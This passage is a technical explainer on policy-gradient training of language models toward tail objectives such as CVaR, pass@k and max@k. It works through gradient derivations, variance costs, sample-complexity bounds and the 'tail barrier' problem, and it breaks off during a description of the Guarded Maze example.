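# Gradient variance and wasted samples in tail-focused policy optimization for language models

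## Policy gradients, quantiles and tail objectives

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text, to improve answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other fields. The usual goal is a high average score. Tail-focused methods instead pursue a tail objective, which depends mainly on the lowest or highest scores that a model's answers earn. A company has reason to care about the lowest scores if one bad answer from its model can do serious harm. The highest scores matter when a team samples a hundred candidate programs and keeps one that passes its tests.

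### From a prompt to an update

A training step begins with a prompt x, such as a math problem, for which the model samples N complete answers, called rollouts. The N rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, describes a run with 64 rollouts per question. Each rollout receives a reward, either from a program that checks the final answer or from a second model that predicts human preferences. The training algorithm turns each reward into a weight, often called an advantage, and makes rollouts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

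The model is the policy, π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. The checker's verdict has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, so the algorithm cannot differentiate the reward directly. It relies on a simple identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters,

∇ E[R] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

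The last expression is an average over the model's own answers, and N rollouts are enough to estimate it:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), with wᵢ = Rᵢ.

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The vector ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the score function of rollout i, the direction in parameter space that makes that rollout more probable. The formula treats a whole answer as a single action, even though the model writes it token by token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) defended this treatment in *Back to Basics*, arguing that the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. Practical systems also limit how far one step may move the model, but most of the methods relevant here keep the weighted sum and change the weights.

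A second group of N rollouts for the same prompt would give a different g. Gradient variance measures how much these estimates spread around their mean. When it is high, many steps partly cancel each other, and training needs more rollouts or smaller steps to make the same progress.

### Baselines

Suppose that all rewards lie between 90 and 100. Under plain REINFORCE every sampled rollout then gets a large positive weight, poor ones included, and the direction of the update depends heavily on which answers happened to come up. Subtracting a constant b from every reward, a baseline, removes this common offset. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one:

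E[b ∇ log π(y | x)] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇ 1 = 0.

The proof needs b to be independent of the rollout whose weight it adjusts. A common choice for b is the expected reward. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) write in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that the constant offset it removes is often a dominant source of variance.

Nobody knows the expected reward exactly, so the group has to supply an estimate. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

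bᵢ = (sum of the other N − 1 rewards) / (N − 1).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out a rollout's own reward provides the independence the proof requires. In an invented group of eight rollouts with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, the seven lower rewards average 4, so the best rollout's weight is 12 − 4 = 8. RLOO weights are centered, meaning that they add up to zero in every group.

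GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

wᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

GRPO's designers wanted to avoid the value model used in earlier methods, a second network about the size of the policy that learns to predict rewards. In the example, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 3.24, so the best rollout gets a weight of 7 / 3.24, or about 2.16. Each reward is included in its own baseline, which breaks the independence condition, but the effect is small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly the RLOO weight times (N − 1)/N. In a group of eight, that factor is 7/8 for every rollout, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. Switching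 to RLOO should make only a modest difference, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026).

Dividing by the standard deviation has larger consequences because it changes the objective. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. This weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of gradient going to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both this division and a normalization by answer length. Its main reported benefit, shorter incorrect answers, is therefore little evidence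 about the effect of the division alone.

Because of centering, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward has zero weights and contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With right-or-wrong rewards, such a zero-variance group occurs with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% on Big-Math for groups of eight. Ordinary average-reward training therefore already uses much of its generation budget on rollouts that do not change the model.

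Researchers disagree about how much gradient variance matters for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues varied a setting that trades variance against bias while training a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences, and the unbiased, highest-variance setting reached the highest reward. They attribute this to the pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few plausible tokens, which keeps destructive updates rare. The experiment optimized average reward, with every rollout contributing, so the result may not hold for objectives that give most rollouts no weight.

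### Quantiles, CVaR and best-of-k

Let R be the reward of a randomly sampled answer. Its α-quantile is the smallest value that R stays at or below with probability at least α:

q(α) = min{ r : P(R ≤ r) ≥ α }.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward beyond such a threshold. The lower-tail version, as Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is

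lower-tail CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q(α)],

and the upper-tail version, which Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, introduced as a training objective, is

upper-tail CVaR = E[R | R ≥ q(1 − α)].

The tail level α is the fraction of outcomes that the objective counts. These formulas are exact for rewards that vary continuously. For a finite group of N rewards, the working rule is to average the αN lowest or highest, splitting any ties at the boundary.

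Two further quantities describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Putting an observed success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sampled n answers, with n at least k, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of size k contains one of them:

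1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a reward of 6 or more counts as correct in the invented group, three of eight rollouts pass. The estimate of pass@2 is then 1 − 10/28, or 0.64, while the naive formula gives 0.61. The estimator assumes independent draws from the model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying it to the test cases of a single submission, which are not separate attempts.

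Max@k extends the idea to graded rewards. It is the expected highest reward among k sampled answers,

max@k = E[max(R₁, …, R_k)],

and it equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. For k = 2 the group of eight offers 28 pairs. The rollout with reward 12 wins seven of them, the one with reward 7 wins six, and so on down to the worst, which wins none. The average over all pairs is 196/28, or 7. The table gives the share with which each reward enters the four objectives, and the value that results.

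| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5 |
| Lower-tail CVaR, α = 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Upper-tail CVaR, α = 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9.5 |
| Max@2 | 0 | 1/28 | 2/28 | 3/28 | 4/28 | 5/28 | 6/28 | 7/28 | 7 |

CVaR gives zero weight to six of the eight rewards, while max@2 gives gradually more weight to higher-ranked rewards. As k grows, max@k shifts more weight toward the top, and at k = 4 the best rollout gets half the total weight.

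### Avoiding bad answers and finding excellent ones

Lower-tail and upper-tail objectives pull a policy in opposite directions, though discussions of "risk-sensitive" training sometimes conflate them. Suppose a second policy's answers all earn exactly 5, the same as the mean of the group above. This steady policy is far better by lower-tail CVaR, which is 5 compared with 1.5 for the group above, but far worse by upper-tail CVaR, which is 5 compared with 9.5.

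Interest in the lower tail comes from fields where rare failures have serious consequences. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) shows how to estimate the gradient of CVaR from samples and points to the measure's long use in finance. Greenberg and colleagues also cite driving and robotic surgery. Their maze example shows how the objective changes behavior. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route maximizes the average return, but the long route is better by CVaR.

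The upper tail matters when someone generates many candidates and keeps one. Petersen and colleagues searched for formulas that fit a dataset, and only the best formula found counted. They trained a small recurrent network on twelve benchmark problems with either the upper-tail objective or the average reward. The upper-tail version recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, against 46.7% for the average-reward version. For the formula √x, the rates were 96% and 5%, even though the upper-tail version ended with a lower average reward over all its samples. This is good evidence that the objective can matter a great deal, but the rewards were noiseless and quick to compute, and the model was much smaller than a language model. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that the typical uses for language models are code generation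 and theorem proving.

An upper-tail objective depends on a reliable way to pick out the best answer, and much of the upper tail's value is lost without one. On 164 programming problems, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples and unit tests to select among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%.

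It also presupposes variety. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the second draw adds almost nothing to the first. The standard measure of variety is policy entropy,

H = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x).

A policy that chooses among eight answers with equal probability has an entropy of log 8, about 2.08, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. The sum over all possible answers has far too many terms to compute, so training software usually tracks the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution. A rapid fall in this average during training is called entropy collapse. According to an overview on the Substack blog cameronrwolfe, it ends with most of the probability on a single token and nearly deterministic outputs. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the output distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that this helped when a model had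 more attempts. For a 679-million-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

### Tails within a prompt and tails across prompts

A phrase such as "the worst 5% of outcomes" is ambiguous for a language model, because reward varies both between prompts, some of which are harder than others, and between answers to the same prompt. A tail within prompts takes the worst or best answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Benchmark pass@k has this form. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), for example, computes it for each problem and takes a plain average over the problems. A tail across prompts ranks the prompts by their average reward and counts only the hardest or easiest ones. A third option takes the tail of all rollouts pooled across prompts, which mixes the two sources of variation.

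Whether the tail is taken within each prompt or pooled across prompts determines which rollouts train the model. Suppose we add a second, harder prompt to the example above, with eight rewards that all lie below 1. At α = 1/4, taking the lower tail within each prompt selects the two worst answers to each. Pooling selects four answers to the harder prompt and none to the other, so the update depends more on the prompt's difficulty than on the quality of any answer.

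Greenberg and colleagues similarly distinguish the conditions an agent faces from the actions it takes. In their maze, the guard is a condition and the route is an action. They want training to concentrate on bad conditions while still learning from the strategies that succeed there. If we treat the prompt as the condition and the answer as the action, the analogous aim is to train on hard prompts while still learning from good answers to them, which a pooled lower tail does not guarantee.

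Whichever tail a developer chooses, most rollouts fall outside it. Greenberg and colleagues report that α often lies between 0.01 and 0.05 in risk-averse reinforcement learning. At α = 0.05, the update uses only about three rollouts from a group of 64. The developer still has to generate all 64, and generating rollouts takes up most of the compute in this kind of training, according to cameronrwolfe. For the upper tail, Poiani and colleagues proved that learning a near-optimal policy for max@k can require k times as many samples as learning one for the average. The practical questions are how much gradient noise and wasted compute result from training on so few rollouts, and how much of each better methods can eliminate.

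## Why the gradient of a tail objective is noisier

Tamar and colleagues derived the gradient of CVaR for the lower tail, and reversing signs gives the upper-tail version. Their derivation shows why the gradient is noisier and why the formula subtracts a quantile, an unusual term that a developer cannot leave out.

### Deriving the CVaR gradient

Let f(r) be the probability density of rewards under the current policy, and write q for the α-quantile. The tail contains a fraction α of the probability, and CVaR is the average reward inside it:

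∫ f(r) dr = α,

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ r f(r) dr,

where both integrals run over rewards r ≤ q. A change to the model's parameters reshapes f, and it also moves q, since the boundary of the worst α depends on the whole distribution. The Leibniz rule covers integrals whose limits move. The right-hand side of the first equation stays fixed at α, so differentiating gives

0 = ∫ ∇f(r) dr + f(q) ∇q.

The second equation becomes

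∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ r ∇f(r) dr + q f(q) ∇q ].

The difficult term is f(q) ∇q, because a batch of samples offers no direct way to measure how the quantile will move. By the previous line, however, it equals −∫ ∇f(r) dr. Substituting this leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (r − q) ∇f(r) dr.

The identity behind REINFORCE then turns the integral into an average over samples. Nobody can compute the gradient of log f for a language model, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the score function of the whole rollout can take its place:

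∇CVaR = E[ (R − q) ∇ log π(y | x) | R ≤ q ].

The proof assumes bounded rewards that vary continuously. For discrete rewards, the paper suggests adding a tiny amount of smooth noise, though its Tetris experiments used discrete scores without trouble. Right-or-wrong rewards are harder to handle because the whole tail can earn the same reward, which makes the gradient vanish.

### Why the quantile is required

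Unlike an ordinary baseline, the q in (R − q) generally changes the expected gradient. An ordinary baseline has no effect on it because score functions average to zero over all answers. Over the worst answers alone, their average is generally not zero and points toward making those answers more likely.

In the previous section's invented group of eight, the lower tail at α = 1/4 contains the rewards 1 and 2, so the quantile q is 2. The factor (R − q) is −1 for the worst answer and 0 for the next, so the update makes the worst answer less likely. Without q, the factors would be 1 and 2, and the update would make the two worst answers more likely. Adding 100 to every reward would then strengthen this mistake, although it would not change which policy is best. Subtracting q cancels the added constant because q also rises by 100.

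Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error has no limit. The reward follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, θ is the only parameter, and α is 1/2. Raising θ by one unit raises the CVaR by one unit, so the true gradient is 1. Leaving out q gives 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. (Their appendix prints the θ term with the opposite sign, which moves the reversal to negative θ but does not affect the argument.)

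Another way to write the formula makes the role of q clearer. For a rollout in the tail, R − q equals min(R, q) − q, and for any other rollout min(R, q) − q is zero. The sum can therefore run over all rollouts, and over all rollouts a constant does drop out:

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ min(R, q) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with q held fixed.

The CVaR gradient is thus an ordinary policy gradient for a reward capped at q. A developer can still subtract a baseline, as long as they subtract it from every capped reward in the group, not only those in the tail.

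### Estimating the quantile from the same group

Since nobody knows q, the standard algorithm estimates it from the group itself. It sorts the N rewards, takes the one in position αN (rounded up) as the empirical quantile q̂, and computes

g = (1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), summed over rollouts with Rᵢ ≤ q̂.

With N = 16 rollouts and α = 1/8, two rollouts fall in the tail. The second-lowest reward is the empirical quantile, so that rollout's weight is zero and only the lowest-reward rollout contributes to the gradient. If the two rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, the lowest rollout gets a weight of (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15. The developer generates sixteen answers, and the step uses only one of them, making it less likely. With eight rollouts at the same α, the only rollout in the tail would also be the empirical quantile, so its weight would be zero and the model would never change.

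Estimating q also adds bias. Because score functions do not average to zero in the tail, an error in q̂ passes directly into the gradient. An estimate of the CVaR value is much less sensitive, as a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev makes clear. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, state it as

CVaR = max over k of { k − (1/α) E[max(k − R, 0)] }.

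The maximum is at k = q, where the slope is zero, so a small error in q hardly changes the estimated value. The same error can change the policy gradient more, because the zero slope does not make the gradient insensitive to q.

To gauge the size of the bias, suppose that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the score functions in the tail have the same average at every reward. With α = 1/8, the expected update has 47% of the correct length when N = 16 and 86% when N = 64. A larger learning rate can compensate for an update that is only too short, but when score functions differ across the tail, the bias also changes the update's direction. The bias also depends on the convention for q̂. With N = 16, a threshold halfway between the second- and third-lowest rewards would give both tail rollouts a nonzero weight and bring the expected length to 94% of the correct value.

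Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their convergence guarantee holds only if the bias vanishes during training, so groups must keep growing. They suggest (log i)⁴ samples at step i, or about 2,300 at step 1,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a language-model run with a fixed group of 16 or 64.

Some later methods avoid relying on a single batch for the quantile. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep a running estimate and move it part of the way toward each new batch's quantile. A running estimate is harder to maintain when every prompt has its own quantile and each prompt comes up only a few times in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict the threshold from the prompt and the tail level, on the grounds that selecting the tail from the batch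 makes the resulting error hard to analyze. A poorly trained predictor would add its own errors.

### How the variance grows as the tail shrinks

To isolate the noise from the bias, suppose that q is known exactly. Write s for a rollout's score function, G for the true CVaR gradient, and T for the average of (R − q)²‖s‖² within the tail. A rollout in the tail contributes (R − q)s/α to the estimate, and any other contributes zero. The squared contribution therefore averages T/α² over a fraction α of the rollouts, which comes to T/α overall. Hence

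variance of the CVaR gradient = (1/N) (T/α − ‖G‖²).

For the average reward with baseline b, the corresponding expression is

variance of the ordinary gradient = (1/N) (E[(R − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖∇E[R]‖²).

Noise in a single rollout is usually much larger than the signal, so the subtracted terms matter little. If T is also about as large as E[(R − b)²‖s‖²], the CVaR gradient has about 1/α times the variance of the average-reward gradient. Its variance then scales as 1/(αN), as if the developer had sampled only αN rollouts. At α = 0.05, matching the variance of average-reward training takes about 20 times as many rollouts.

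This comparison assumes that rewards, measured from q or b, and score functions are of similar size inside and outside the tail, which may not be true. If the worst answers include rare disasters, T is larger and the penalty exceeds 1/α. Score functions can also raise the penalty. Under the softmax function that language models use to choose tokens, an improbable token has a larger gradient with respect to the model's output scores than a probable one, so bad answers that are also unusual would add more noise.

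Rewards that bunch together near the quantile have the opposite effect on T. With uniform rewards, a narrower tail means smaller distances from q, and T falls in proportion to α². But the true gradient becomes smaller as well, so the useful measure is variance relative to the squared gradient. Here a lower limit holds without any assumption about sizes. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so T ≥ ‖G‖², and

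variance / ‖G‖² ≥ (1 − α)/(αN).

The two sides are equal only if every rollout in the tail contributes the same vector. Language-model rollouts differ greatly, so the actual ratio will be much higher. With this estimator, the ratio grows at least as fast as 1/α for any reward distribution.

Experiments in other areas of reinforcement learning are consistent with the analysis. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) studied agents that must keep the probability of a costly failure below a threshold, and found that CVaR-based estimates became unstable as the threshold tightened. Their method instead estimates the mean and variance of the cost from the full batch and uses them to bound the tail. It was the only method they tested that reliably stayed within the threshold in all three environments. However, the bound must hold for every distribution with that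 mean and variance, so the method is cautious and rules out some safe policies.

The plain estimator works with enough samples. For their main Tetris experiment, Tamar and colleagues set α = 0.05 and played 1,000 games per update, which leaves about 50 in the tail. The resulting controller had a better CVaR but a lower average score than one trained on average score. Groups in language-model training are far smaller, although a training step usually averages over many prompts, which reduces the noise in the update.

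### What sampling from the tail would save

Most of this variance comes from spending rollouts on outcomes that then receive zero weight. Greenberg and colleagues calculated what a training run would gain if it could draw every rollout from the tail. Their Proposition 1 states that, when the error in the quantile is negligible,

variance with tail sampling ≤ α × variance with ordinary sampling.

The proof uses importance weights, which correct for sampling from a different distribution by multiplying each contribution by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. In the tail distribution every bad outcome is 1/α times as likely as before, so each importance weight equals α. A contribution of (R − q)s/α becomes (R − q)s, whose average square is T instead of T/α. The expected gradient stays the same, and the variance becomes

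(1/N) (T − ‖G‖²),

which is at most α times the earlier expression. At α = 0.05, 64 rollouts from the tail would give an estimate at least as precise as 1,280 ordinary ones.

Greenberg and colleagues connect this to training speed through a known convergence bound for policy-gradient methods. The bound limits the expected squared length of the true gradient, which is zero when no small change can improve the policy. It has one term that shrinks as the number of training steps grows and a second that is proportional to the variance of the gradient estimate, so extra steps alone do not remove the second term. Cutting the variance by a factor of α cuts that term by the same factor, which they say restores the sample efficiency of average-reward training.

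Tamar and colleagues saw a gain of this kind in Tetris. At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, only two games fall in the tail, and importance sampling from a modified version of the game made training converge more than twice as fast. The proposition describes an ideal, because it requires knowing which outcomes are bad before sampling them. Errors in q̂ can also make the importance weights grow without limit, if the estimated tail includes outcomes that the sampler almost never draws. Greenberg and colleagues therefore approximate the tail with a cross-entropy sampler, which learns to pick difficult conditions, and they clip the importance weights.

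### The prompt weight in pass@k

For the upper tail, pass@k shows the same problem in a form closer to language-model practice. Let p be the probability that one answer to a prompt is correct. As *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, the chain rule gives the gradient directly:

∇ pass@k = ∇ [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

Here ∇p is the ordinary gradient for right-or-wrong rewards, so for a single prompt the pass@k objective changes only the length of the expected update. Across prompts, it shifts training toward those with low success rates. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) identifies the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) as the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail. One more correct answer affects the result only when they do. For k = 8, the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) is about 3.8 at p = 0.1 and about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at p = 0.9. It falls below 1, the weight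 in ordinary training, once the model solves the prompt more than about 26% of the time.

*RSPO* (2025) justifies the steep decline in weight by arguing that raising an already high enough success rate gains almost nothing and takes probability away from other answers that might earn more reward. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand. This reasoning is sound for the objective, but the weighting makes the gradient noisier. Prompts with large weights are those where correct answers are rare, and the plain estimator learns only from correct answers. At a success rate of p = 0.1, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 43% of the time, while at p = 0.9 nearly every rollout is correct but the weight is so close to zero that they contribute almost nothing.

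An estimator can concentrate the signal on even fewer rollouts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes a leave-one-out method that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method weights each rollout by the group's pass@k result minus the result without that rollout. An incorrect answer always gets zero, because removing it doesn't change the result. A correct answer gets 1 if it is the only success in the group and zero otherwise. The gradient is therefore zero unless exactly one of the k answers is correct, which happens with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1).

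| Success rate p | Prompt weight, k = 8 | Chance of exactly one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 38% |
| 0.125 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.00007% |

Even at the most favorable success rate, p = 1/8, about 61% of groups produce no update. This method still gives the correct pass@k gradient on average, but only groups with a single success contribute to it. It ignores groups with two or three successes, which also contain information about how to solve the problem. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* likewise describes the REINFORCE estimator for pass@k as unbiased but high in variance.

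### Is the cost in the estimator or the objective?

A better method might remove the noise that comes from how the gradient is estimated, but some noise may be inherent in the objective. The capped-reward formula is a useful test because it uses every rollout without changing the objective. Mead and colleagues proved that if the cap equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximizes the average capped reward also maximizes CVaR.

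Using every rollout does not by itself remove much noise. Suppose the cap equals the current policy's quantile. All rollouts above it then have the same capped reward, so they can affect the update only through a common baseline. If the size of the score function is unrelated to reward, the best constant baseline lowers the average squared contribution by at most a fraction α, or 5% at α = 0.05. Mead and colleagues still report that their method consistently outperforms methods that discard rollouts. A likely reason is that their cap targets the best policy's quantile, which tends to be higher than the current policy's early in training, so more than a fraction α of the rollouts fall below the cap and keep distinct rewards.

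Lower bounds on sample complexity address the objective itself, since they apply to every possible learning algorithm. Poiani and colleagues studied a setting with S states, A actions and H steps per rollout, and asked how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. For ordinary reinforcement learning the known requirement is of order

S A H³ log(1/δ) / ε².

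For the best of K rollouts, they constructed problems on which every algorithm needs at least on the order of

K S A H³ log(1/δ) / ε².

They also gave an algorithm that matches this rate when ε is small, so the factor K is exact for the hardest problems in this setting. The algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model of the environment and plans with it, without using policy gradients.

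A choice between two actions shows where the factor of K comes from. Both actions succeed with probability p of about 1/K, but one has a success probability higher by a small amount Δ. Over K attempts, choosing the better action raises the chance of at least one success by roughly KΔ, so to reach accuracy ε, an algorithm must detect a difference Δ of about ε/K. Telling the actions apart takes on the order of p/Δ² samples, which is (1/K) × K²/ε² = K/ε².

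With K = 100, for example, two actions might succeed 1.0% and 1.1% of the time. Choosing the better one raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63.4% to 66.9%, but identifying it takes on the order of 10,000 samples. With only one attempt, the same gain would come from choosing an action that succeeds 53.5% of the time over one that succeeds 50% of the time, and identifying the better action would take about 200 samples.

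A similar result holds for the lower tail. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) bounds regret, the total CVaR a learner loses by not choosing the best action from the start. For A actions and n trials, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(An/α), compared with √(An) for the average reward. Reaching the same regret per trial therefore takes 1/α times as many trials. The hard case compares an action that succeeds with probability 1 − α with one that succeeds slightly more often. These actions are hard to tell apart because they differ only in how often they fail, and both fail rarely.

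The number of samples needed can grow faster as α shrinks when rewards arrive over many steps. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives a lower bound on this number for CVaR that grows as 1/α², while the best earlier bound grows roughly as 1/α. The earlier bound grows faster with the length of the task, so the new one is stronger only when α is small relative to that length.

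In the simplest settings, the minimum number of samples needed grows as 1/α, as does the variance of the plain estimator. Better estimators can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed on typical problems, but they cannot improve on the 1/α rate on the hardest ones. Greenberg and colleagues' Proposition 1 does not contradict this, because sampling from the tail requires control over the environment's randomness, which the learners in Wang and colleagues' analysis do not have.

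Poiani and colleagues' bound has limited implications for language models. It is a tabular result, so the algorithm learns about each state separately. A language model's state is a prompt plus the text so far, and there are far too many of these for S to be meaningful. A language model also generalizes between similar texts and starts from a pretrained policy. At most, the ratio K might carry over, but not the sample counts.

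The theorem's setting also differs from language model training in what is unknown. In the theorem, the learner does not know how actions lead to new states. When a language model writes text without outside tools, the next state is the old text plus one token, but the developer does not know which answers will earn a high reward. The two-action example still applies if each action represents an approach with an unknown success rate.

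Poiani and colleagues also let the policy adapt to the results of earlier attempts, while standard best-of-k sampling draws answers independently. In one constructed problem with many attempts, adapting raises the achievable score by at least about 24%. This difference matters less for the factor K, because remembering earlier attempts doesn't help in the two-action example.

The bound's most important restriction is that it describes worst cases, where the success rate is about 1/K. If a model solves a prompt half the time, its pass@8 is already 99.6%, so training can barely improve it. How much the factor of K matters in practice depends on how many prompts in the training set have success rates near 1/K.

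## How discarding rollouts can remove the learning signal

Sampling more rollouts reduces the noise described in the previous section, but it doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for some tail objectives even when the policy is poor. Researchers describe both problems as waste, along with two others that need different remedies.

The mildest case is a rollout that gets zero weight because it lies outside the tail. The rollouts inside the tail still give roughly the right gradient direction on average. A flat tail, where the worst outcomes all earn the same reward, is more serious because the rollouts inside the tail also get zero weight and training stops. The optimizer can also miss successes, because a lower-tail objective discards good answers when their reward is high. Mead and colleagues list these as separate weaknesses of the standard CVaR method. Zero-variance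 groups, by contrast, also occur in ordinary average-reward training.

### Flat tails

Greenberg and colleagues call a flat tail a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if its quantiles are the same at every level up to β, so the worst fraction β of its outcomes all earn the same reward. For example, a model that scores zero on a quarter of its answers, and never lower, has a 0.25-tail barrier.

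If α is smaller than β, the whole tail lies inside the barrier, and the quantile q equals the barrier's reward. A rollout on the barrier gets weight R − q = 0, and a rollout above it gets zero because it is outside the tail. A better estimator would not help, because the objective itself is flat. If training turned a few failures into successes, the worst fraction α of outcomes would still all be failures.

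Return capping uses every rollout but has the same weakness. Once the cap equals the barrier's reward, all rollouts have the same capped reward. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the cap, slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding smooth noise to discrete rewards. This makes the CVaR formula valid, but on a barrier the resulting gradient is only as large as the noise.

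### Successes that never reach the optimizer

Greenberg and colleagues define "blindness to success" as a run of training steps in which the estimated α-quantile never rises above the β-quantile of the policy at the start of the run. During that run, no rollout with a reward above that β-quantile enters the update. The policy can still improve by making its worst outcomes rarer. On a tail barrier, however, all outcomes in the tail have the same reward, so the update provides no learning signal.

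Their Theorem 1 limits the chance of escape. If a policy has a β-tail barrier with β > α, and the developer samples N rollouts in each of n steps, then

P(escape within n steps) ≤ n e^(−2N(β − α)²).

For N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.04 = −32, so the chance of escape over a million steps is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

In the proof's first step, the estimated quantile is the 20th-lowest of 400 rewards, so it exceeds the barrier only if fewer than 20 rollouts land at the barrier, although 100 are expected to. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent draws strays far from its mean, shows that this is extremely unlikely. If 20 or more rollouts land there, the gradient is zero, the policy does not change, and the next step has the same odds. Adding the probabilities over all steps gives the factor n. Larger batches make escape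 less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately.

With 16 rollouts, a common group size for language models, the theorem's bound is too weak to be useful. For the same α and β, the bound for one step is e^(−1.28), or 0.28, and the total passes 1 after four steps. A group this small estimates the quantile poorly, so some signal can get through by chance. With α = 1/8, as in the previous section's example, and β = 1/4, if exactly one rollout lands on the barrier, the estimated quantile lies above it and the update makes that failed rollout less likely. At most one rollout lands on the barrier in about 6% of groups, and only these groups can change the model. With β = 0.9, such groups practically never occur. At α = 0.05, even these groups provide no signal, because the tail of a group of 16 is a single rollout whose weight is always zero.

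The theorem also assumes that the policy stays the same after a zero gradient. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on other prompts can still raise or lower its success rate on a prompt with a tail barrier.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their Guarded Maze, where the short guarded route has the better average and the long safe route has the better CVaR. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8-by-8 maze and has 160 steps to reach the target. Step penalties are capped at a total of 32 points. Every episode in which the agent meets no guard and never reaches the target therefore scores exactly −32, and this shared score creates the barrier.

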